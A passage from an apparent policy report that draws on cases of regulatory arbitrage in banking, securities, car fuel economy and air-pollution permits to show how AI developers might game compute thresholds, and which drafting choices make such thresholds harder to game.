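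So a cost of half a percent of profits was enough to visibly change the sizes of banks, which suggests that AI developers close to a threshold might also react to costs that look trivial. What banks reported also differed from what they did, which is a reason to discount developers' own estimates of what a law will cost them. But the method depends on how well banks can control their size. If some banks can't turn away deposits precisely enough to stop at $9.9 billion, fewer will bunch below the threshold than would like to, and the method may underestimate what the duties cost.

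Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates on some loans. Share prices around news of the Act implied that investors expected banks above the thresholds to face higher net regulatory costs. Banks with little room left to grow before crossing a threshold apparently preferred fewer, more profitable loans.

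Some banks only delayed crossing the threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, by Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Once a bank has to pay for the extra duties, it has a reason to spread the cost over more assets.

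Banks also bunched below a much lower threshold, $250 million in assets. Above it, they faced a more demanding assessment under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires regulators to check whether banks serve the whole of their local communities, including poorer areas. A poor result could count against a bank when it applied to open a branch or merge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes how banks kept their assets just below the threshold, and infers that they considered the extra regulation more costly than slower growth. For the higher Dodd-Frank thresholds, at $50 billion and $250 billion, Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported only anecdotes of companies staying just below them.

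Some firms responded to the cap on debit card fees by forming partnerships. A financial technology company with millions of customers can have a bank with less than $10 billion in assets issue its cards, and the two can share the uncapped fees. The think tank ICLE, a critic of size thresholds, sees these partnerships as largely a way around the $10 billion line. Unlike a bank that stops growing to stay under that line, the partners give up no business.

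The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says asset thresholds leave little opportunity for arbitrage because they are simple and objective. A bank does have little room to manipulate how its assets are counted. It can still limit its assets to stay below a threshold, but then it really is smaller than it would have been.

Regulators partly fixed the problem with the $50 billion line in 2019, when they replaced a single category of large banks with four, so that each step up added fewer duties. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years from 2016 to 2023 and found that the change reduced bunching just below the line. The smaller steps may not explain the whole reduction, since the lowest new category starts at $100 billion, and banks between $50 billion and $100 billion lost most of their special duties. At the $10 billion line,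 Congress removed the stress tests in 2018 but kept the fee cap and the bureau's examinations.

The Federal Reserve also plans to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, because inflation and economic growth push banks over them even when the banks' relative size and risk stay the same. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), some of these thresholds haven't changed in four decades.

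A developer that stops training just short of 10^25 operations would be acting much like a bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion in assets. However, outside auditors check a large bank's accounts every year, while hardly anyone checks a developer's compute total.

### Shrinking on the reporting date

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital. Regulators determine how much by scoring each bank on its size, complexity, links with other banks and similar indicators. The score is roughly the bank's average share of the sampled banks' total activity, in hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk), and a bank that scores from 230 to 329 must hold 1.5%.

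These steps are notches. A bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 235 needs €9 billion of extra capital. If it lowers its score to 229, a fall of less than 3%, it needs only €6 billion. Under the original rules, most of the figures behind the score came from the last day of the bank's financial year, so the bank could reduce its activity in December and build it up again in January.

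Behn and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end and got lower capital requirements as a result. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. This pattern suggests that the capital surcharge was a cause, though quieter markets in late December and some countries' use of year-end figures to tax banks could also have contributed. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's own research attributed about half of the year-end contractions to window dressing, the practice of adjusting a balance sheet to look better on the reporting date. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives.

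Naylor (2024) explains that one bank's window dressing can also affect other banks, because the score measures each bank's share of total activity. Suppose a bank with 10% of the total changes nothing at year-end, while every other bank cuts its activity by 10%. The first bank's share rises to 11%, and it may need more capital. A threshold for AI models set relative to the rest of the industry could have the same weakness.

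The Committee proposed measuring more often. It asked for comments on using quarter-end, month-end or daily averages and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. If a bank with otherwise constant derivatives holdings cut them by 20% for the last five days of the year and then restored them, a year-end measurement would fall by 20%, but a daily average over the year would fall by only about 0.3%.

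| How the regulator measures | Fall in the measured figure |
|---|---|
| On the last day of the year | 20% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 5% |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 1.7% |
| Average of every day | 0.3% |

With month-end averages, the bank could still get the full 20% reduction by shrinking at the end of every month, though that would be far more disruptive. Daily averages would require it to actually stay smaller all year.

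The Basel Committee published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) had proposed using averages for certain indicators in its own surcharge and smaller steps between surcharge levels. It had not finalized the rule by December 1. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a group of financial trade associations asked the Federal Reserve to average derivatives monthly instead of daily, which would weaken the rule for derivatives, where banks had made some of their largest adjustments.

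An AI developer could similarly time a release or an evaluation to suit a rule, but it can't temporarily lower a model's training compute, because the total only goes up.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, used both the timing of its reports and a change of legal form. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they sell securities and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet.

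The accounting standard FAS 140 allowed a firm to treat a repo as a sale if it had given up effective control of the securities. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received. Lehman reasoned that this cash wouldn't be enough to buy replacements if the other side failed to return the securities, so it no longer controlled them. Lehman otherwise did exactly what it did in an ordinary repo, according to the report of Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner who investigated Lehman's collapse, as quoted in Institutional Investor.

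Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before a quarter ended, then borrowed again soon afterwards to buy the securities back. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Lehman removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet at the end of 2007, and $49 billion and $50 billion at the ends of the next two quarters. By the examiner's figures, this reduced Lehman's reported net leverage, a ratio of assets to equity, from 13.9 to 12.1 in the second quarter of 2008. Lehman did this to reassure investors and rating agencies, who were watching that ratio, rather than to stay under a legal limit.

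Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had approved its annual accounts. New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young over its part in the affair, and the auditor settled for $10 million in 2015. An audit checks whether a company has followed the accounting rules, so it offers limited protection when the rules allow a misleading result. In 2011 the American accounting board removed the test that had made the amount of collateral matter.

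Like Lehman, a provider that classifies the computation used to generate a teacher model's outputs as part of the teacher's training would be choosing the label that gives the lower figure. Lehman had an auditor who could have objected, but most providers' compute totals are not audited.

### Conduits that kept the risk with the bank

Before the crisis, banks also moved large amounts of assets off their balance sheets for years at a time. A bank set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy loans and securities. The conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that it repaid by selling new paper. Investors bought this paper because the bank promised to cover the debt if the conduit couldn't repay them.

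Under the capital rules, a bank that guaranteed investors directly against losses on assets generally needed as much capital as if it owned the assets, typically 8% of their value. A short-term liquidity guarantee, which supposedly protected against temporary trouble in selling new paper, required only a tenth as much under the American rules of 2004, and none before that. On $10 billion of ordinary loans, the 2004 rules therefore required $80 million of capital instead of $800 million. But banks wrote these liquidity guarantees so that investors would normally be paid before losses on the assets reached them, which gave investors almost the same protection as a direct guarantee.

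Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits that held $1.3 trillion of assets. They found that banks designed the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and that banks with less capital did so more. An earlier version called regulatory arbitrage the main motive for setting up conduits, but the published version calls it "an important motive". The change is sensible because conduits also gave banks cheap funding, which would have attracted them even without capital rules.

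In August 2007 investors began refusing to buy new paper, and the guarantees came due. According to Acharya and colleagues, the banks bore almost all the losses, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The 2010 version by Acharya and colleagues reports that the shares of banks with more exposure to conduits did worse at the start of the crisis, which suggests that shareholders understood where the risk was. This is the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage among the financial examples because the banks changed the legal form of their lending but kept nearly all of its substance.

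Regulators responded by looking at who controlled the conduit and bore its risks. In 2009 the American accounting board changed its standards so that banks had to bring many conduits back onto their balance sheets. In January 2010 bank regulators ended an exemption that had kept those assets out of the capital calculation. By then much of the market had collapsed, so it's hard to tell how well the new rules would have worked in a boom.

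A developer that placed a model in a separate company while keeping control of it would resemble a bank with a conduit. The difference is that the bank's losses eventually showed who had kept the risk, while the harm from an AI model would fall largely on the public.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, mainly so that investigators can trace criminal money. A customer can avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. Congress made this an offence, called structuring, in 1986. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court defined structuring as breaking up a single transaction above the threshold into two or more separate ones to evade the reporting requirement.

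Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case summary, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a casino employee told him that casinos and banks had to report large cash transactions. He then went to several banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. Prosecutors charged him with structuring, and a jury convicted him.

The statute punished anyone "willfully" violating it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring itself was illegal. It was not enough that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious", since someone might make small deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars.

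Congress rejected that result within nine months. It removed the willfulness requirement effective September 1994, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. Prosecutors must still show that a defendant knew of the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

The stricter rule was also used against lawful businesses. Tax investigators began to seize money from shops and restaurants that regularly deposited amounts just under $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that most of the money in the cases it sampled had come from lawful business. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting the tax agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from crime or that someone had structured to hide another crime. A pattern of figures just below a threshold is easy to detect,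 but many innocent people produce one too, so a rule that depends on purpose needs better evidence than the pattern alone.

Partners who divided a training run to keep each share below a compute threshold would be doing something similar to people who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. The stages of training would be easier to link, though, because each later stage has to start from the weights of the one before, while cash carries no sign of which deposits belong together.

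### Linked securities offerings

A company that sells shares or bonds to the public in the United States must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is slow and expensive. Some offerings are exempt, such as those that are small or mostly limited to wealthy or professional investors, so a company might try to divide one large offering into several that each qualify. Securities law addresses this without relying entirely on proof of a bad motive.

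The SEC's answer is a doctrine called integration. As the law firm Carter Ledyard explains, if two seemingly separate offerings are really one, the combined offering may fail the conditions of the exemptions that the company was relying on. Under a test from 1962, the SEC asked five questions:

- Were the offerings part of a single plan of financing?
- Did they involve the same class of security?
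- Did they take place at about the same time?
- Did the company receive the same kind of payment?
- Did it raise the money for the same general purpose?

No single answer to the five questions was decisive, so companies found it hard to predict whether their offerings would be integrated. A safe harbor, or guaranteed exception, covered companies that waited six months between offerings. In 2020 the SEC replaced the five questions to reduce this uncertainty and encourage companies to raise money, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Proposes Changes to Rules Governing Integration of Exempt Offerings*. Under the new Rule 152, in force since March 2021, a company avoids integration if it can show that each offering meets the requirements for registration or an exemption on its own.

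The rule adds four safe harbors, including one for offerings at least 30 days apart. Olshan's *The SEC Rebuilds the Integration Principles Guiding Concurrent Private and Public Offerings* describes the change from six months to 30 days as a way to avoid exhaustive analysis of the facts. The shorter wait also makes it easier to split one offering into several. One popular exemption allows sales to no more than 35 investors who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. With a 30-day wait, a company could have sold to 35 new ones every month, so the SEC limited the total to 35 over any 90 days.

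The SEC also kept a more general safeguard. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments Harmonizing the Exempt Offering Framework* points out that Rule 152 does not protect a series of transactions that complies technically but is part of a plan or scheme to evade registration. Combining a waiting period with this safeguard is attractive for drafting because ordinary companies get a clear rule and the SEC can still challenge contrived arrangements. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the company must establish that each offering qualifies, which puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the transactions.

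Casper and colleagues propose a six-month rule for models that a developer publishes and then reuses, which works like a waiting period between securities offerings. But a company knows about all its own offerings, while a firm that continues training another developer's model may not know how much compute has already gone into it.

### Why many banks left a known device alone

*Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) tested whether financial firms exploit every gap they find, as the cases so far could suggest. It looked at trust preferred securities, which almost all American banks could issue from 1996 until Dodd-Frank. A bank set up a trust, which sold the securities to investors and lent the proceeds to the bank. For tax purposes, the bank's payments to the trust were interest on a debt, so the bank could deduct them from its profits. But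 regulators let the bank's parent company count the money toward its core capital, as if shareholders had supplied much of it.

Banks as a group used the device heavily. From 1996 to 2007, they raised regulatory capital by issuing these securities while buying back more common stock than they issued, according to the 2014 version of the paper by Boyson and colleagues. This replaced shareholders' money, which absorbs losses at once, with something closer to debt.

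Boyson and colleagues predicted that only some banks would want to do this. Each bank has a mix of debt and capital that suits its business. If that mix comfortably meets the regulator's requirements, the bank is unconstrained. It gains nothing from extra regulatory capital and can get the same tax deduction from ordinary debt. A constrained bank wants to take more risk than its capital allows, so it has a reason to pay for the device.

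The evidence supported this. Constrained banks issued the securities, and the others generally did not. The constrained banks were also riskier, did worse in the crisis and used several forms of regulatory arbitrage at once. Two popular explanations mattered much less: that banks expected a government rescue because they were too big to fail, and that managers' pay encouraged risk-taking. The evidence that these banks were constrained is indirect, because nobody can observe how much capital a bank would choose to hold without the rule.

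This fits the earlier comparison of Firm A and Firm B, in which only the firm close to the threshold gained from staying under it. It also suggests that a regulator with few staff should look first at firms that the rule actually constrains, and check whether those that use one avoidance method also use others.

Congress ended this practice in the Dodd-Frank Act by phasing these securities out of core capital for larger bank groups. Groups with less than $15 billion in assets could keep counting the securities they had already issued. Congress measured assets as of December 31, 2009, nearly seven months before the Act became law, so no group could shrink below the threshold in time to qualify.

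AI developers far from a threshold probably resemble the unconstrained banks. However, outsiders can get some idea of how close a bank is to the minimum from its published capital ratio, while few developers publish enough to show how close they are to a compute threshold.

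## How did firms respond to environmental thresholds and tests?

Researchers can weigh cars and measure the air near factories, so they have been able to check how firms responded to environmental rules against independent evidence. Thousands of American plants accepted pollution limits to stay in a less strictly regulated category, which reduces harm if the limits are enforced and are lower than what the plants would otherwise emit. Japanese car makers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel targets, which increased harm. European car makers improved their cars' performance in laboratory tests far more than on the road.

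### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and for many years the targets fell in steps as weight rose. Under the targets for 2010, the target was 16 kilometres per litre for a car weighing 1,260 kilograms but only 13 for one weighing 1,270 kilograms. Each maker had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so adding ten kilograms to the lighter car lowered the target for its whole fleet. Each step, or notch, gave makers a reason to add just enough weight to reach it.

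Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching at these steps in data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They sorted the vehicles into ten-kilogram groups and found more than twice as many at each step as at nearby weights. By comparing this pattern with a smooth one, they estimated that makers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of vehicles. After the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, so buyers' tastes are unlikely to explain them. The 10% is a share of the versions on sale, so the share of cars sold could be higher or lower.

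The extra weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that the extra deaths cost roughly $1 billion a year.

Japan had a reason to base its targets on weight, since a single target for all cars would cost the makers of large ones much more to meet. In simulations by Ito and Sallee, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target if companies could not trade. But a single target with trading was more efficient still, because a maker of heavy cars could pay another company to exceed the target on its behalf and had no reason to add weight. Japan made a smaller change, setting its 2030 targets along a smooth curve so that no single weight brings a sudden benefit, though each extra kilogram still eases the target a little.

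In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's AI model also gets a looser limit if it starts from a larger model. But it can only choose among existing models, whereas a car maker can add weight to its own cars.

### Cars that counted as trucks

American fuel-economy rules set separate targets for passenger cars and light trucks. For the 2005 model year, a maker's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks 21. A maker whose fleets just met these targets could raise both averages, without saving any fuel, by getting a 24-mpg car reclassified as a light truck.

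A vehicle could qualify as a truck through features that had little to do with hauling loads. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small family car launched in 2000, qualified because its rear seats came out to leave a flat cargo floor. Subaru raised its 2005 Outback, a four-wheel-drive estate car, partly to meet the ground-clearance test for off-road vehicles. Some buyers wanted the space and height anyway, so it is hard to say how much the fuel rules influenced these designs.

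Regulators later narrowed the truck category. From the 2011 model year they counted many two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars, and from 2012 a flat cargo floor qualified a vehicle as a truck only if it also had three rows of seats. But they kept separate categories for cars and trucks, so makers still had a reason to design vehicles as trucks. That reason became much weaker in 2025, when Congress cut the fines for missing the targets to zero.

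A developer that drops a user cap from its licence to qualify for the EU's open-source exemption also changes one feature to enter a less strictly regulated category. But dropping the cap lets more companies use the model, whereas the truck designs saved no fuel.

### Laboratory results and road results

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel-consumption rating, according to a summary of research by the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee for the Cato Institute. The EU then introduced a carbon dioxide standard based on these ratings, and several countries tied car taxes to them. The ratings came from a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers.

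Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' fuel consumption ratings with records of their fuel use on the road. For 2014 models, road consumption was on average more than 50% above the rating. The gap had grown so much since the policies began that about 65% of the apparent improvement was false. If ratings fell by 2 litres per 100 kilometres, real consumption fell by only about 0.7.

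The Cato Institute summary values the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. At its assumed value of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, that is 30 million tons a year.

Driving habits and traffic also affect fuel consumption on the road, but they could explain the trend only if they had worsened steadily with each new generation of cars. Tricks also explain only part of the gap. The EU standard led makers to adopt new technology faster, as Reynaert shows in slides on the research, but some of that technology saved less fuel on the road than in the test. For example, a system that switches off the engine whenever the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway.

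Car buyers may even have benefited when carmakers gamed the test. Gaming was cheaper than building more efficient cars, and in simulations by Reynaert and Sallee, carmakers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh the harm to buyers from misleading ratings, even when the ratings fooled them. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to complain. The extra carbon dioxide harms everyone, including people who never bought a car.

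Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and run their emission controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. American law bans such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Volkswagen went further than makers that chose favourable tyres to flatter their cars in a test, because it made its cars work differently during tests and lied about it.

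The fraud was discovered after researchers measured exhaust on the road with portable equipment. In 2017, the EU began to require road tests for nitrogen oxides and introduced a more realistic laboratory test for fuel consumption. Since 2021, new cars have also carried fuel meters so that the European Commission can compare rated and actual fuel consumption. In its first comparison, petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. The gap is much larger for some plug-in hybrids, which drivers often don't charge. An investigation published by IJ4EU, a fund for cross-border journalism, found that many cars subsidised as clean by Italy, France and Romania emitted far more on the road.

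If a law's duties depended on a capability test, a developer could likewise prepare a model to suit the test. But a compute threshold applies to the entire actual training run, so the developer would have no separate sample to prepare.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides each year whether counties meet national limits on particles in the air. A county that fails must impose tougher rules on its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites collect particles on a filter that staff must replace and analyse, so the EPA lets these sites measure on only one day in six. It publishes the dates a year in advance.

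Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite images to measure air pollution on the other five days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, on average, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. When a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, the gap was more than 7%. When levels had been far below the limit, there was no gap.

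A six-day cycle is useful for research because almost nothing else in nature or business follows one. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others.

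Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so factories or other polluters must have produced most of the gap. Large gaps were more likely in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can easily shift production.

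This response reduced pollution a little. If pollution falls by 1.6% on one day in six and stays the same on the rest, the true average falls by about 0.3%. But the monitors record a 1.6% drop, so the county looks cleaner than it is.

Measuring more often would fix much of this. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou did find gaming at some that were far from a daily monitor. Measuring daily costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day, so switching all 600 or so six-day sites to daily measurement would add about $12 million a year. Satellites could help at lower cost. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* notes that satellite data are free and cover the whole country every day, though it is expensive to start processing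 them.

A developer could similarly assess the risks of its internal models at a convenient time. California largely lets developers choose when to do this, whereas the counties had to work around dates the EPA set.

### Plants that accept a limit

Under the main American air-pollution permit programme, a plant that could emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year is normally a "major source". The threshold is lower for the most hazardous chemicals and in areas with dirty air. Major sources face stricter monitoring and reporting, and new ones may have to install the best available pollution controls. Regulators classify a plant by its "potential to emit", which is what it would emit at full capacity. A plant that could emit 150 tons a year by running day and night is therefore a major source even if it closes every evening.

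A plant can leave the major source category by accepting a binding emissions limit in its permit, for example 95 tons a year. It might agree to run for fewer hours, make less of its product or install a filter. Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source. *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting to Assure Permits Adhere* (2021), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, counted 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019, more than twice the 12,282 major sources.

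This is lawful avoidance that the regulator offers, and it can do good. It cuts emissions by 55 tons at a plant that would otherwise have emitted 150. A plant that was going to emit 95 tons anyway gives up nothing, but the public still gains a legal guarantee that it won't expand without a new permit.

The benefit depends on whether anybody can check the limit. The auditors examined 529 limits in 16 permits for natural gas plants in Colorado and Oklahoma. For 102 of the limits, they could not tell from the paperwork whether the limit was technically accurate. Another common fault was too little monitoring to show whether pollution controls worked as well as the permit assumed, which affected 55 limits. The auditors had chosen states with many such plants, so the rates may not hold nationwide.

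A 2018 study by the Environmental Integrity Project, a non-profit group, examined 21 wood-pellet plants. Most such plants were synthetic minor sources under a programme that set the major-source threshold at 250 tons. Their permits often required only that they emit less than 249 tons and did not limit pellet production, although a federal court had found in 1988 that regulators could not enforce such blanket limits in practice. Seven of the 21 plants had broken their limits, and four more had permits that did not require the necessary controls.

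Plants just below the threshold deserve the most attention, because a small error puts them over it. The EPA expects state and local agencies to inspect every synthetic minor source at 80% or more of the threshold at least once every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024) identified 18 plants in Texas that appeared to fit this description and found that the state had not visited 11 of them in six years. In the Los Angeles region, the local agency had not visited 27 of 109. Texas replied that no law required it to track these plants, and the Los Angeles agency denied that its plants fell into this category.

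The fix is to limit something an inspector can count, such as hours of operation or tons of product, and to measure chimney emissions. The EPA agreed to the 2021 audit's recommendations, which included regular reviews of a sample of permits. When the 2024 audit appeared, the agency had not settled on an acceptable response to any of the nine recommendations.

A developer that stops training just below 10^25 operations resembles a synthetic minor source, except that it accepts no binding limit and faces no scheduled inspection.

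### Plant changes in phases

An existing major source needs a new permit, with stricter controls, if a project would significantly raise its emissions, which for nitrogen oxides means by at least 40 tons a year. A company planning changes that would add 60 tons a year could present them as two projects of 30 tons each. It would emit the same amount and change only how regulators measure it, unlike a synthetic minor source, which limits its emissions.

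The EPA adds changes together if they are "substantially related", a policy it confirmed in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). Changes can be related technically, as when a new furnace can't run without a new fuel line, or economically, as when neither investment would be profitable without the other. Making two changes at the same time is not enough to relate them. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, but evidence that the company planned them as phases of one investment can overturn this presumption.

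In 2006 the EPA considered writing a more exact test into its regulations, but it gave up because it could not find a clear line. A broad test could have covered too much. In a 1993 memorandum about a research site belonging to the manufacturer 3M, the EPA treated separately funded research projects as related because they all served the site's basic purpose. It later worried that, on this reasoning, almost any two activities at a plant would count as one project. The EPA announced its present policy in January 2009, suspended it, proposed to revoke it in 2010 and finally kept it in 2018.

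Two stages of training on the same weights would easily count as substantially related, but a three-year presumption would be of little use for AI models, which are usually out of date well before then.

### Forests and roads in pieces

EU law requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve a project that is likely to have significant effects. For many types of project, national governments may set size thresholds for deciding which need one. Ireland set its thresholds at 70 hectares for new forests, 100 for land reclamation and 50 for peat extraction. It added together adjoining forests that the same applicant had planted within three years, but did not count those planted by other landowners.

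The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). By then, farmers and developers had cleared 59 sites in the Burren, a rare limestone landscape in western Ireland. The sites covered 256 hectares, an average of about four hectares each, and none had needed an environmental assessment. No peat project in Ireland had ever had one.

Ireland argued that the European Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court answered that it did not need such proof, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law. Ireland had considered only the size of projects, not their nature or location, and had left developers able to get around the law by splitting projects. Ireland now also examines projects below its thresholds case by case. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects*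 (2025) covers this practice.

The second ruling concerned a single developer, the city of Madrid, which divided the rebuilding of its ring road, the M-30, into 15 projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of road, and only one of the 15 was that long, though the whole scheme was far longer. The city said it had not intended to avoid the law. In the CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the Court repeated that splitting a project cannot defeat the purpose of the law. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 projects belonged together, based on how close, similar and interdependent they were. According to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, the victory came late, when the road was almost complete.

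In a dispute under the AI Act, the Commission could cite these rulings to argue that courts should interpret a threshold in light of the law's purpose. If two linked companies each did part of a model's training, the Commission could apply the Madrid factors by analogy and point out that the second company started from the first one's weights and pursued the same plan. It could also argue that it need not prove intent to avoid the rules, since the Court did not require such proof in either case.

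A court could not rely on these rulings to ignore the 10^25 threshold. Ireland's thresholds were national rules, and the Court could set them aside because they conflicted with a broader duty in EU law to assess any project with significant effects. The AI Act's threshold is itself part of EU law. The Act's closest equivalent to that broader duty is the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

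The consequences also differ. Ireland had to change its law, and Madrid risked losing its approvals. A developer under the AI Act could be fined, and courts are reluctant to punish a private company for breaking a rule it could not have predicted from the text. The Court's separate doctrine against abuse of EU law, developed mainly in cases about farm subsidies and tax, does apply to companies. But it requires evidence that the company's essential aim was to gain the advantage, and the Commission would not need that evidence under the environmental rulings.

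Several independent firms that each add some training to the same model resemble the landowners in the Burren. However, nobody has to approve the next stage of training, whereas a landowner usually needs permission for the next project, and the authority can then take the earlier ones into account.

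## Which drafting choices make a threshold harder to game?

A compute threshold is harder to game when the total includes any teacher model the developer controls, when related companies count as one, and when a regulator can extend the rules to a capable model below the threshold. The EU has a version of the third measure and parts of the first two. California combines related companies only for its revenue test. Each measure makes a law less predictable or more expensive to follow, and most of the evidence on whether they work comes from the regulation of banks, chips and factories.

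### What goes into the total

Casper and colleagues set out seven principles for counting compute and cost. Under these principles, all the compute and money a developer puts into making a particular model counts unless the rule exempts it. If a rule instead lists what to count, a developer can leave out anything the drafter forgot. They exempt open models and free data. They also want to avoid penalising work that reduces risk, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to do less of it. Developers would report the total item by item so that somebody else could audit it.

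The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends a narrower count. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its exclusions are sensible. For example, developers often save memory by repeating part of a calculation instead of storing the result. The Forum leaves out these extra operations, which don't make the model any better. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, so a model with 7.5 × 10^24 operations by the Forum's count may have used 10^25 in total.

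The Forum's definition of a model is more doubtful. It counts models separately if a developer trains them separately and then combines them in one product, unless the developer also trains them together. A company could train five models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and offer them through a single chat window, with software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Training them would take 4.5 × 10^25 operations in total, but no single model would exceed the EU threshold. The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of a base model every six months, and they could use their own evaluation to decide which is best.

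The choice of method matters most when the teacher is unreleased. Suppose the teacher has 300 billion active parameters and takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It generates 5 trillion tokens for the student, and the developer keeps those tokens private. Training the student takes another 4 × 10^24 operations.

| Item | Operations | Full project count | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
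|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | Counts | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Writing the student's training text | 3 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the student | 4 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Total | | 5.7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

Only the full count puts the student over the EU threshold.

Full counting would also raise the totals of nearly all other developers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies also use compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A legislature that switched to full counting but kept the 10^25 figure would in effect lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

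Somebody would also have to decide which experiments belong to which project. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise similar questions, such as whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They expect states to answer differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's does not. They also expect regulators to audit suspicious totals, which would cost both sides money without making anyone safer.

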